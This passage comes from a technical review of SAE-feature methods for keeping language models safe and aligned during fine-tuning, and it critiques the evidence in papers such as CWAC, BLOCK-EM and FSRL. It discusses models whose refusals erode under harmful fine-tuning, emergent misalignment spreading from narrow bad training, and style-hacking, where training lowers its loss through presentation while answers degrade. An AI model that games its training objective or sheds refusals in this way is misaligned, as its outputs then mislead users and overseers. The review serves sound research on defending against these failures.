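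The protection weakens when training is more aggressive. In five-epoch runs with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, five times the default, CWAC's harmful score reached 68, compared with 80 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The paper doesn't report harmful scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the harm fine-tuning caused. In the learning-rate test, ordinary fine-tuning already had a harmful score of 53, apparently at the lowest rate, $10^{-7}$. This is 200 times smaller than the default, so the model may have given many harmful answers before fine-tuning. A penalty that only preserves the original features shouldn't make a model much safer than it originally was, so the original score would be a useful check on what CWAC is doing.

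### Feature penalty or weight projection?

Only the feature penalty constrains SAE features, and an appendix tests it separately from the weight projection. The table gives average harmful scores, recalculated from the three task scores because two of the paper's printed averages don't match them. The larger error is for projection alone on Llama-2, where the paper prints 17.82 instead of 14.49.

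| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Feature penalty only | Projection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.15 | 19.57 | 14.49 | 12.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.24 | 19.69 | 17.11 | 10.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.78 | 31.89 | 19.25 | 23.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.74 | 19.97 | 17.01 | 10.07 |

The feature penalty alone lowers the harmful score by 29 to 33 points, about as much as ASFT does in the same experiment, which supports the use of feature constraints. In FPO's safety-feature test, by contrast, constraining safety features made attacks succeed more often. CWAC's penalty explicitly freezes its features, so the difference is consistent with the suspicion that FPO's test suppressed the safety features.

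But projection alone does better on all four models. Adding the feature penalty lowers the harmful score by a further 2 to 7 points on three models and raises it by almost 5 on Mistral. Peng and colleagues say the combination has the lowest harmful scores across all models, but in this table projection alone scores lower on Mistral.

The CWAC paper mentions no repeat runs with different random seeds, and the results seem to vary a lot. For Llama-3 on AGNEWS, ordinary fine-tuning scores 65.47 in the main experiment and 44.25 in the ablation, with no explanation. The gap between ordinary fine-tuning and any of the defences is large enough to hold despite this variation, but a difference of a few points between versions of CWAC may not be.

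The ablation also lacks a run that penalises changes to the whole activation vector. Peng and colleagues justify the SAE by arguing that constraining entire activations would limit learning on the new task. None of the five other defences they test constrains activations during training, so the experiments don't test this argument. A run that penalised 100 random features would also help show whether the choice of features matters, because freezing almost anything on harmful prompts might preserve some refusals.

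### Does theory require both constraints?

Peng and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that neither constraint is enough alone. For a layer with weights $W_0$, input $\mathbf h_0$ and activation function $f$, they approximate the change in the output as

$$\Delta\mathbf y\approx f'(W_0\mathbf h_0)\odot\big(W_0\,\Delta\mathbf h+\Delta W\,\mathbf h_0\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. They argue that constraining weights removes only the second term, because the input can still change by $\Delta\mathbf h$.

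For a fixed prompt, however, a layer's input can change only if weights in an earlier layer change. In a two-layer model that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, freezing both weights keeps the output constant, but freezing only $w_2$ doesn't, because tripling $w_1$ still triples the output. The argument therefore applies only when a constraint leaves some weights free, as CWAC's projection does.

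If an exact projection covered every weight matrix and the remaining parameters stayed fixed, no activation on the recorded harmful prompts could change. The first layer would give the same output, so the second would receive the same input, and so on through the network. A feature penalty on those prompts would then always be zero. In CWAC, the penalty can affect training because the projection is approximate and covers only part of the network.

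The objection to activation-only constraints is sounder, because keeping activations fixed on some harmful prompts doesn't guarantee that they stay fixed on others. But the projection has the same weakness, since $\Delta W X=0$ covers only the recorded inputs, and combining the constraints doesn't remove it. The final step of the argument gives an upper bound on the output change, and this bound shrinks when both kinds of drift shrink. This shows that controlling both is sufficient to limit the output change, but not that it is necessary.

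### Were the test prompts really new?

CWAC uses harmful prompts to train the SAE, record the baseline features, calculate the penalty and build the projection. Peng and colleagues describe the test prompts as unseen and the baseline prompts as held out, but don't report how they split the data. They name one collection, drawn from JailbreakBench, HarmBench, AdvBench and BeaverTails, as the source of both the safety test and the harmful examples mixed into training. If the test prompts overlapped with those used to build the constraints, CWAC could score well by preserving refusals only on those prompts. If they overlapped with the harmful examples mixed into training, ordinary fine-tuning could also look worse, because the model would have learned harmful answers to the test questions.

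On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with yes, no or maybe answers, Mistral's accuracy rose from 64.53% with ordinary fine-tuning to 90.72% with CWAC. The other three models scored between 93% and 95% with ordinary fine-tuning, so Mistral's low baseline is unusual. All five rival defences also scored below 63% on Mistral. There is no obvious reason why a constraint meant to preserve refusals would improve medical knowledge. More likely, training was unstable for Mistral or the scorer failed to recognise many of its answers, and CWAC happened to avoid the problem.

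### Are safety directions separate from other abilities?

Selective protection works best if the directions that support safety contribute little to other abilities. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from its aligned version's and took the main directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers.

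Neither kind of update was concentrated in the candidate subspace. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace preserved more of the update's effect than keeping a random part of the same size, but this was true for the effects on both mathematics and harm. The subspace therefore seems to contain directions that strongly affect behaviour in general.

In a second test, 20% of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on this mix raised its maths accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the candidate safety directions from such updates reduced both the gain in accuracy and the rise in harmfulness. It lowered maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, without further reducing harmfulness.

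Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how much the main directions of two updates, or of two sets of activations, overlap:

$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain $k_1$ and $k_2$ perpendicular unit vectors, respectively. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. For aligned models, the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped most. The weight results also held for models whose safety training used only DPO, so these results are relevant to preference optimisation. In activations, harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with mathematics prompts than with another set of harmful prompts.

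This is strong evidence against protecting safety by blocking a whole subspace, but weaker evidence against protecting individual features. Suppose two mathematics prompts give the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2), and two harmful prompts give (5, 4) and (4, 5). Both pairs span the same plane, so their overlap is 1. But adding the two entries gives 3 for each mathematics prompt and 9 for each harmful one, so a single direction separates them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, cite earlier work that found such a direction for refusals. Removing it made aligned models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. An SAE feature could be similarly selective, even though the weights that produce it are also used for other tasks.

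CWAC's ablation suggests that, because of this sharing, safety constraints can lower task accuracy. Projection alone lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6 to 9 points on all four models. The feature penalty alone lowered it by 7 to 10 points on three of them and raised it slightly on Llama-2, so choosing features didn't clearly reduce the loss. Using both constraints gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on every model. Adding a second constraint shouldn't normally recover accuracy lost to the first, so this result needs repeating.

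### Other defences that use SAE features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) ran a better-controlled test of feature penalties in *BLOCK-EM*, though on a different problem: emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give incorrect financial advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading beyond finance.

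They looked for features that changed during ordinary fine-tuning, then tested whether adding a feature's direction made the original model misbehave and subtracting it repaired the misaligned one. This left 20 features at layer 20. For a feature that increases with misalignment, the penalty at each token is

$$\max\big(0,\;z_\theta-z_{\mathrm{base}}\big)^2$$

and for features that decrease, the sign is reversed. If the original value is 2, a rise to 3 costs 1 and a fall to 1 costs nothing. CWAC would penalise both changes.

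Without the penalty, 40% of answers to general test prompts were misaligned. A moderate penalty cut this to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. A penalty 100 times stronger cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 avoided most of this incoherence, with misalignment falling from 38% to 3%. The same 20 features also worked when the training data came from other subjects, such as health and law.

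Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose features with 44 prompts and tested on 29 others, after confirming that none overlapped. At high penalties, the method worked better on the selection prompts than on the test prompts, which shows why CWAC's lack of a split between the two matters. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, so the result depended on which features were chosen. A KL penalty on outputs gave a worse trade-off between safety and learning the task. Constraining the last layer, where FPO applies its penalty by default, was much less effective than constraining layer 20.

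Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs of training, even with a strong penalty and with the later layers frozen. Restoring the original model's layer-20 activations while the model generated its answers removed the misalignment, so the cause was at or before that layer. A new search there found other features that could also control misalignment, and penalising them too kept it lower. Misalignment had apparently returned through features outside the first 20, and the same might happen with CWAC's 100.

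Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare their method with four others, but none of these penalises dense activations, the original vectors that the SAE splits into features. Wang and colleagues compare SAE features with dense activations theoretically. Their method trains refusals into a model and uses SAE directions to initialise a low-rank adapter. They prove that, if safety depends on $r$ directions, SAE features can recover all of them with a small error, while the dense method always has an error of $\sqrt{r-1}$. But their dense method keeps only one direction, the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe answers, so it must miss the other $r-1$. The proof also assumes that each concept has its own SAE feature. A fairer comparison would let the dense method keep $r$ directions and measure refusals and task accuracy after the same fine-tuning.

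## What happens when training may act only through sparse features?

Preference training that acts only through SAE features can lower the preference loss almost as far as ordinary fine-tuning, but this hasn't reliably produced good answers. In the broadest test, the model's writing became incoherent even though none of its original weights had changed. Methods that make narrower or smaller edits have done much less damage.

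### Penalise drift or restrict the route?

FPO lets training change every weight but adds a penalty when an answer's largest features drift. A stricter method freezes the model and trains only a small component that edits its SAE features at one layer, so training can change the model's behaviour only through those edits.

This rule closes some of the gaps in FPO's penalty. Training can't change the later layers or the part of the edited layer's activation that the SAE can't reconstruct. Removing the component also restores the original model exactly, whereas a model trained with FPO keeps its new weights.

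However, the rule restricts edits to the SAE's features without limiting their size. An edit can raise a feature by 0.1 or by 100, and the later layers may then receive activations unlike any they received in training. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities while the component is active. The component and the SAE also have to run for every token the model generates, while FPO needs its SAE only during training.

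### An adapter that edits features

In September 2025, *The Anatomy of Alignment* introduced Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), in which training acts only through sparse features. Despite its name, FSRL applies the SimPO loss to a fixed set of preference pairs and samples no answers during training. The experiments used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12.

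At each token, the adapter receives the layer's activation $\mathbf h$ and returns one number $v_i$ for each SAE feature:

$$\mathbf z=W_a\mathbf h+\mathbf b_a,\qquad v_i=\mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\max(0,\,|z_i|-\tau_i)$$

A positive $v_i$ strengthens feature $i$ and a negative one weakens it. If the raw value $z_i$ lies between $-\tau_i$ and $\tau_i$, the adapter does not change the feature. Training sets the thresholds $\tau_i$ along with the weights $W_a$ and biases $\mathbf b_a$.

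Meanwhile, the SAE's encoder calculates the original features $\mathbf f$ from the same activation. FSRL adds the two vectors, sets negative results to zero, and returns only the difference to the residual stream:

$$\mathbf f'=\max(0,\ \mathbf f+\mathbf v),\qquad \mathbf h'=\mathbf h+W_{\mathrm{dec}}(\mathbf f'-\mathbf f)$$

The frozen later layers then continue from $\mathbf h'$. Suppose three features, "giving instructions", "politeness" and "bold text", have the values 3, 0.5 and 0. The adapter's raw values are 0.8, −2 and 0.05, and every threshold is 0.1. Then $\mathbf v$ is (0.7, −1.9, 0) and the new features are 3.7, 0 and 0. The activation moves by 0.7 along the "giving instructions" direction. It moves by −0.5 rather than −1.9 along the "politeness" direction, because a feature can't fall below zero.

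The training loss adds a sparsity term to SimPO:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SimPO}}+\alpha\,\|\mathbf v\|_1$$

This L1 penalty on the edits makes the adapter leave most features unchanged. After training, it edited an average of 95 of about 65,000 features per token in the 2B model and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9B model.

The adapter for the 2B model has about 151 million weights in $W_a$ alone. But training it took 52 GB of memory and about 50 minutes per epoch on one GPU, compared with 93 GB and an hour and three quarters for full fine-tuning with SimPO.

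*The Anatomy of Alignment* also gives a proof that FSRL's edits are equivalent to a restricted kind of LoRA update. LoRA adds low-rank matrices to a model's weights, and with enough rank it can turn one model into any other of the same shape. If FSRL can make only some of LoRA's changes, LoRA's power is an upper limit on what FSRL can do. The equivalence therefore doesn't support the FSRL team's conclusion that their method inherits this power. The proof also assumes a network without residual connections, which Gemma has. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much a single-layer adapter can learn.

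### A low loss and broken answers

The FSRL team trained the adapter on UltraFeedback and compared it with full SimPO fine-tuning. For the fully fine-tuned models, they trained the 2B model themselves and used the SimPO team's public 9B model. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are length-controlled, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Version | Preference loss | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
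|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Original | 6.99 | 8.48% | 53.45% | 55.77% | 30.11% |
| 2B | Full SimPO | 2.19 | not reported | 4.40% | 61.35% | 50.28% |
| 2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 0.98% | 7.05% | 56.10% | 41.95% |
| 9B | Original | 6.09 | 34.71% | 75.73% | 61.02% | 33.86% |
| 9B | Full SimPO | 2.74 | not reported | 77.78% | 59.4% | 58.24% |
| 9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 62.08% | 43.69% |

FSRL achieved 92% of full fine-tuning's reduction in loss on the 2B model and reached a lower loss than full fine-tuning on the 9B model. Yet its win rates fell almost to zero. When asked for actors who had started on Broadway, the 2B model ran words together and switched between scripts. The loss doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the probabilities of answers already in the dataset. The team present FSRL as a diagnostic tool, not a competitor to full fine-tuning, but without win rates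 for the SimPO models we can't directly compare answer quality.

On the 9B model, full SimPO kept the original score in school mathematics (GSM8K) while FSRL lost all of it, so preference training doesn't necessarily cause the loss of ability. On the 2B model, FSRL kept slightly more mathematical ability than full SimPO, but both lost most of it. The full 2B run also seems to have gone wrong, which makes it a poor baseline.

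The gains on MMLU are probably not gains in knowledge. In the FSRL experiments, the original models scored only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but *YaPO* (Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues, 2026) measured 57.6% and 72.4% for the same two models. The low starting scores may therefore reflect how the FSRL test prompted the models or read their answers, and training may have changed the form of those answers.

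An earlier version of the 2B adapter reached nearly the same preference loss (2.60) and still scored 44% on GSM8K. It used a different SAE, allowed feature values to fall below zero, and edited about 360 features per token. Learning through features therefore doesn't have to destroy mathematical ability, but it isn't clear which difference between the two versions mattered.

The FSRL team suspect that the adapter pushes style features to extreme values because SimPO has no KL term to discourage this. Lowering the learning rate didn't make the text much more coherent. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding a KL term. Adding a penalty on feature drift would be just as informative, because it would show whether the two kinds of constraint work better together.

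### Do the edits reveal what the data reward?

To find out what the adapter had learned, the team asked a language model to sort the SAE features by their text descriptions. "Alignment" features concerned topics such as honesty, ethics and refusal, and "style" features concerned presentation, such as punctuation, lists and code formatting. Compared with the features normally active in the model, the share of style features under the adapter was 155% higher at 2B and 256% higher at 9B. The share of alignment features was 44% lower at 2B and 54% lower at 9B.

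The team read this as suppression of alignment concepts. But the method section suggests that the shares describe the adapter's own output. If so, a low share means only that the adapter edits those features less often, and it could be leaving them unchanged.

A better test is to cancel the trained adapter's edits to one group of features and measure the preference loss again. The last column shows the loss for a new adapter trained without style features from the start.

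| Model | Original model | Full adapter | No alignment edits | No style edits | Neither | Retrained without style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 | 5.45 | 3.90 |
| 9B | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 4.10 | 2.62 |

The 2B adapter depended on style. Cancelling its style edits undid 58% of the improvement in loss, while cancelling its alignment edits undid about 1%. The team call this style-hacking, meaning that the policy lowers its loss through presentation without improving the content.

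The case is much weaker at 9B, where cancelling the style edits undid only 21% of the improvement. The retrained adapter achieved 96% of the original improvement without using any feature labelled as style. Other features could apparently produce nearly the same improvement, so the original adapter's reliance on style doesn't show that the preference data required it. The retrained adapter may still have used many style features that the classifier missed, because the classifier found only 23 of the 67 style features in a check against one person's labels for 300 features of the 9B model's SAE.

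The edits reflect both the preference data and which layer 12 features can change the output with little sparsity penalty. Full fine-tuning can change every layer and may fit the same pairs differently. Comparing the same features before and after full SimPO training would separate these explanations, but the team leave that comparison to future work. The incoherent answers are another reason for caution, since the people who compiled UltraFeedback did not prefer incoherent text.

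Removing style features improved some scores. The retrained adapters scored higher on TruthfulQA, by 4.0 points at 2B and 0.7 at 9B. At 9B, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 0.2% to 5.6% and GSM8K from 0% to 18.6%, but both remained far below the original model's scores. At 2B, GSM8K fell further, from 7% to 2%.

### One learned vector for every prompt

FSRL calculates new edits at every token, while a simpler method adds one fixed vector everywhere. In the FSRL experiments, vectors made from the average difference between preferred and rejected answers reduced the 2B model's preference loss only from 6.99 to 5.39 at best. A single vector probably can't express everything in a broad preference dataset, but it may be enough for a narrower aim.

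YaPO ("Yet another Policy Optimization"), which Bounhar and colleagues introduced in January 2026, learns such a vector from preference pairs. It returns the edits to the model in the same way as FSRL, but with the same $\mathbf v$ at every token:

$$\mathbf f'=\max(0,\ \mathbf f+d\,\mathbf v)$$

During training, $d$ is randomly 1 or −1. With $d=1$, the vector should make the preferred answer more likely, and with $d=-1$ it should make the rejected answer more likely. The loss is close to DPO's:

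$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf v}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}-d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathbf v}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathbf v}$ is the model with the edits and $\pi$ is the unedited model. The printed loss omits the minus sign, so minimising it as written would teach the opposite preferences. Bounhar and colleagues call YaPO reference-free, but the unedited model acts as a reference in the loss. The vector is defined over SAE features, but it need not be sparse itself, because the loss has no term that pushes most of its entries to zero.

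YaPO's dense counterpart is Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2024. BiPO uses the same two-way loss but adds its vector directly to the activation, so $\mathbf h'=\mathbf h+d\,\mathbf v$. In Gemma-2-2B, BiPO's vector has 2,304 entries, while YaPO's has about 65,000.

Bounhar and colleagues trained models with both methods on questions about everyday customs in 15 cultural settings. One question asks what American families usually have for dessert after lunch, and the wrong choices are typical British and Australian desserts. Half the questions name the country, and in the rest the model must infer it from dialect and context.

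YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 within 150 steps, while BiPO's stayed above 0.3 after 600. For a single pair, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a 90% probability for the correct preference, and a loss of 0.3 to 74%. Bounhar and colleagues attribute the difference to cleaner gradients in feature space. But it could also arise because YaPO has 28 times as many trainable parameters, or because the same learning rate can move the activation by different amounts in the two spaces. A control with as many random directions as the SAE has features would help distinguish between these explanations.

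The gap in loss carried over to multiple-choice questions but not consistently to written answers, which a language model scored out of 10. These are results for the mixed set, with and without country names:

| Language and model | Choice, original | Choice, BiPO | Choice, YaPO | Written, original | Written, BiPO | Written, YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2B | 35.7% | 39.0% | 50.4% | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
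| Spanish, 2B | 24.8% | 29.2% | 39.3% | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese, 2B | 24.1% | 28.9% | 41.7% | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic, 2B | 19.3% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi, 2B | 31.0% | 32.3% | 56.8% | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |
| Arabic, 9B | 24.1% | 26.5% | 25.6% | 5.22 | 5.60 | 5.67 |

With the 2B model, YaPO scored higher than BiPO on multiple choice in all five languages. But BiPO's written answers scored higher in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and YaPO's English answers scored below the original model's. With the 9B model, the two methods were close on both measures. A third method, which averages SAE features without training, had the highest score for written answers at that size, 5.94.

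Neither method noticeably damaged general knowledge. The 2B model originally scored 57.6% on MMLU, and its average scores for each language were 57.1–57.3% with YaPO and 57.5–57.6% with BiPO. YaPO trained faster but preserved the original score slightly less well. Bounhar and colleagues didn't test mathematics or coding.

They also claim that YaPO generalises to problems such as reducing hallucination and resisting jailbreaks. On four such tests, YaPO raised the 2B model's average score from 1.65 to 1.76, and BiPO raised it to 1.68. But in the published scoring instructions, 4 means a fully fabricated answer or full compliance with a harmful request, so the higher scores suggest slightly worse behaviour, unless the aim was to encourage hallucination and compliance.

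### Choosing features for each prompt without training

If one vector is too crude, another option is to choose different features for each prompt. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, do this without training the model or an adapter. Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment (DSPA) first builds a table of associations from preference pairs, using one SAE at an early layer to describe the prompt and another at a later layer to describe the answers:

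$$A_{ij}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\rho_j(y_{w,k})-\rho_j(y_{l,k})\big]$$

The factor $g_i$ is 1 if prompt feature $i$ is active on an unusually large share of the prompt's tokens, and 0 otherwise. The term $\rho_j$ is the share of an answer's tokens on which answer feature $j$ is active. A negative entry therefore means that, for prompts with $g_i = 1$, answer feature $j$ is more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones.

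For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 most frequently active prompt features, adds up their rows, and selects the 16 answer features with the lowest totals. Suppose the red-wine question activates "asking for advice" and "laundry", and their entries for "filler phrases" are −0.03 and −0.01. The total of −0.04 might put "filler phrases" among the 16. As the model writes its answer, at each token DSPA reduces every selected feature by 20% of the largest feature value, but never below zero. If "filler phrases" is 1.5 and the largest feature is 10, the reduction is 2, so "filler phrases" falls to zero. The reduction has no effect at tokens where the feature is already inactive.

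Wedgwood and colleagues started from models fine-tuned on example conversations and built the table from about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They compared DSPA with DPO, a single dense steering direction, and a fixed set of SAE features for all prompts:

| Model and test | Starting model | DPO | Dense direction | Fixed SAE features | DSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, MT-Bench | 3.91 | 4.36 | 4.32 | 3.49 | 4.39 |
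| Gemma-2-2B, AlpacaEval | 17.54 | 15.82 | 16.94 | 9.33 | 19.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MT-Bench | 4.39 | 5.05 | 4.36 | 4.33 | 5.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 21.12 | 17.39 | 18.88 | 13.56 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, MT-Bench | 4.12 | 5.52 | 4.48 | 3.24 | 4.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 13.47 | 24.60 | 12.95 | 8.58 | 17.83 |

DSPA matched DPO on MT-Bench for both Gemma models. Its lead on AlpacaEval is less impressive, because DPO made the Gemma models worse than they were before training, and Wedgwood and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned DPO only lightly. With Qwen3-8B, DPO worked well on both tests and was clearly better than DSPA. On Gemma-2-9B, adding written instructions to the prompt gave the best AlpacaEval score, 22.51.

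Selecting features for each prompt clearly beat using a fixed set. On Gemma-2-2B, the fixed set nearly halved the AlpacaEval score, but none of the model's scores on five multiple-choice tests fell by more than 0.7 points, so those tests reveal little about writing. DSPA's largest loss on them was also 0.7 points, which alone can't show that DSPA preserves the ability to write or calculate. The MT-Bench results are better evidence, since DSPA improved Gemma-2-9B's answers in coding and mathematics.

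DSPA's floor at zero may help prevent the kind of collapse seen in FSRL. When Wedgwood and colleagues let DSPA strengthen features as well as weaken them, large edits sharply reduced quality. With weakening alone, larger edits did little harm to the 2B model and moderate harm to the 9B model.

With only 250 preference pairs, DSPA scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench for all three models. On Gemma-2-2B, however, DSPA scored 3.95, barely above the starting model's 3.91. RAHF-SCIT, a two-stage fine-tuning method that uses more compute, had the highest AlpacaEval score on every model in this test. Building DSPA's table for Qwen3-8B from the full dataset took less than an hour on one GPU, while DPO took nearly 12 hours on four.

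Wedgwood and colleagues also used DSPA to study what UltraFeedback rewards, examining the 50 features that the table most favoured and the 50 it most disfavoured in Gemma-2-9B. A language model labelled 62 of these 100 as conversational, such as filler, polite openings and requests for clarification, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only six concerned document structure, a smaller share than in the random sample. Both studies found that manner mattered more than topic, but FSRL mostly adjusted formatting, while DSPA mostly adjusted conversational phrases. The studies used different layers, SAEs, starting models and category definitions. Their disagreement suggests that which features are edited depends heavily on the method and doesn't directly show the preferences in the data.

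### Using features to filter the data

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features to choose training data and does not constrain the policy. It selects the 256 features whose activity differs most between preferred and rejected answers, projects an answer's activation onto each feature's direction, and trains a small network to turn these projections into a score. In each of five rounds, the policy writes a good and a bad answer to every question. SparseRM discards the pair if the supposedly good answer gets the lower score, and DPO uses the remaining pairs to train low-rank additions to the policy's weights.

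Filtering improved Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on safety preferences from 78.1% to 79.9%, and Gemma-2-2B's from 73.4% to 79.5%. Much of the benefit may not depend on the chosen features, because scorers that used random directions were only 1.4 to 2.9 points less accurate than SparseRM at identifying the preferred answer. A scorer that used the whole activation was at least as accurate as SparseRM, although the policies trained with it did 0.3 to 1.2 points worse. With about 1,000 test examples, differences that small could be due to chance.

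### What each method changes and costs

The table includes FPO for comparison. Figures for compute come from different hardware, so they give only a rough idea of relative cost.

| Method | What it may change | What it holds fixed | Data and compute | Measured capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | Every weight, with a penalty on drift in the largest features | Nothing | UltraFeedback; 45.5 GB on one GPU (2B) | No standard capability tests |
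| FSRL | SAE features at one layer, with new edits at every token | All original weights and the reconstruction error at that layer | UltraFeedback for 10 epochs; 52 GB and about 50 minutes per epoch on one GPU (2B) | GSM8K fell from 53% to 7% (2B) and from 76% to 0% (9B) |
| YaPO | SAE features at one layer, with one vector for all tokens | All original weights and the reconstruction error at that layer | Pairs about local customs; 10 minutes (2B) or 30 minutes (9B) on eight GPUs | MMLU fell by at most about 0.6 points |
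| BiPO | The whole activation at one layer, with one vector for all tokens | All original weights | The same pairs as YaPO; no separate compute figures | MMLU fell by at most about 0.2 points |
| DSPA | Active SAE features at a later layer, which it can only weaken | All original weights | 250 to 61,000 pairs; under an hour on one GPU (Qwen3-8B) | At most 0.7 points on five multiple-choice tests |
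| SparseRM with DPO | The training pairs, and low-rank additions to the weights | The original weights beneath the additions, but no features | About 1,000 labelled pairs for the scorer, plus pairs the policy writes; two GPUs | No general capability tests in the main experiments |

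## How reliable are sparse features as the thing being constrained?

Sparse features are reliable enough to influence training, but a penalty on them can miss changes that matter. An SAE omits part of every activation, splits some concepts across several features, and may learn different features when retrained. The policy can also start using its activations differently while the SAE stays fixed. These weaknesses matter most when constraining a few chosen features. Penalising many features is safer, but simpler methods may then work just as well.

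### How much of the activation is missing?

The bound on KL divergence allows for reconstruction error, so the size of that error matters. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained SAEs on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The SAEs explained 93.3% of the variance in Llama-3.2-3B's activations, 94.1% in Qwen3-4B's and 94.4% in SmolLM3-3B's.

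If an SAE leaves 6.7% of the variance unexplained, its typical error is about a quarter as long as the activation's typical distance from its mean, because variance is a squared quantity and $\sqrt{0.067}\approx0.26$. Training can change this unexplained part of the activation without changing any feature.

Another common measure compares the model's next-token loss in three conditions:

$$\text{recovered loss}=\frac{H_0-H_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{H_0-H_{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

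$H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace it. The Llama SAE scored 0.95. Suppose the normal loss is 2.5 nats per token and zeros raise it to 12.5. A score of 0.95 then means the reconstruction raises the loss to 3.0, which is a large increase for a language model. The score looks high because it compares this increase with the much larger one caused by zeros.

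Sinha and colleagues also claim that preference training consistently makes activations harder to reconstruct, but their table doesn't show this. In Qwen3-4B, for example, the unexplained variance was 5.9% before DPO and 3.1% after. They measured the two figures at different layers, so the drop doesn't show that DPO made reconstruction easier either. Only three of their 15 comparisons use the same layer before and after training. In those, the unexplained variance rose from 6.7% to 7.3% and from 5.9% to 6.2%, and fell from 5.6% to 5.5%.

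These figures come from a new SAE for each trained model, whereas a constraint keeps the original SAE throughout. The original SAE's error could be larger on the new policy's activations, so anyone using a feature constraint should measure it during training.

Some methods prevent training from using the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. FSRL's adapter adds this reconstruction error back unchanged at the layer it edits. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) discard the error. They insert an SAE after layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, pass only its reconstruction to the later layers, and fine-tune the model to work with that reconstruction. FPO could add a second penalty on changes in the reconstruction error, but penalising changes in the raw activations would be simpler.

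### When a concept has several features

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an SAE can spread a concept over several features. In splitting, a broad concept such as mathematics becomes separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. In absorption, a general feature is unexpectedly inactive on some examples of its concept. A feature for words that start with S might be inactive on "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over its role.

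Ordinary sparsity penalties encourage both. Suppose an activation contains 3 units of a general concept and 4 units of a specific one, in perpendicular directions. Two separate features would have an L1 penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. A single feature along the combined direction would have a penalty of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ and reconstruct the activation equally well. It also uses one active feature instead of two, so training a TopK SAE favours combining them too.

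Feature absorption can leave large gaps in a constraint on chosen features. Suppose a general flattery feature is active in most flattering answers, but in answers about physics a "flattery about physics" feature has absorbed it. If training raises the physics feature's activation from 5 to 8, the general feature stays at zero, so its penalty doesn't change. Bhalla and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their formatting experiments.

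Splitting also changes the strength of a penalty. If one feature represents a concept and rises by 2, the squared change is 4. If two features with the same direction each rise by 1 instead, the squared changes add up to only 2, although the activation has changed by the same amount. FPO's penalty covers both features if they are large enough, but it would still be half as large in the second case.

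More training data doesn't seem to fix absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, and those trained on less data often had less absorption.

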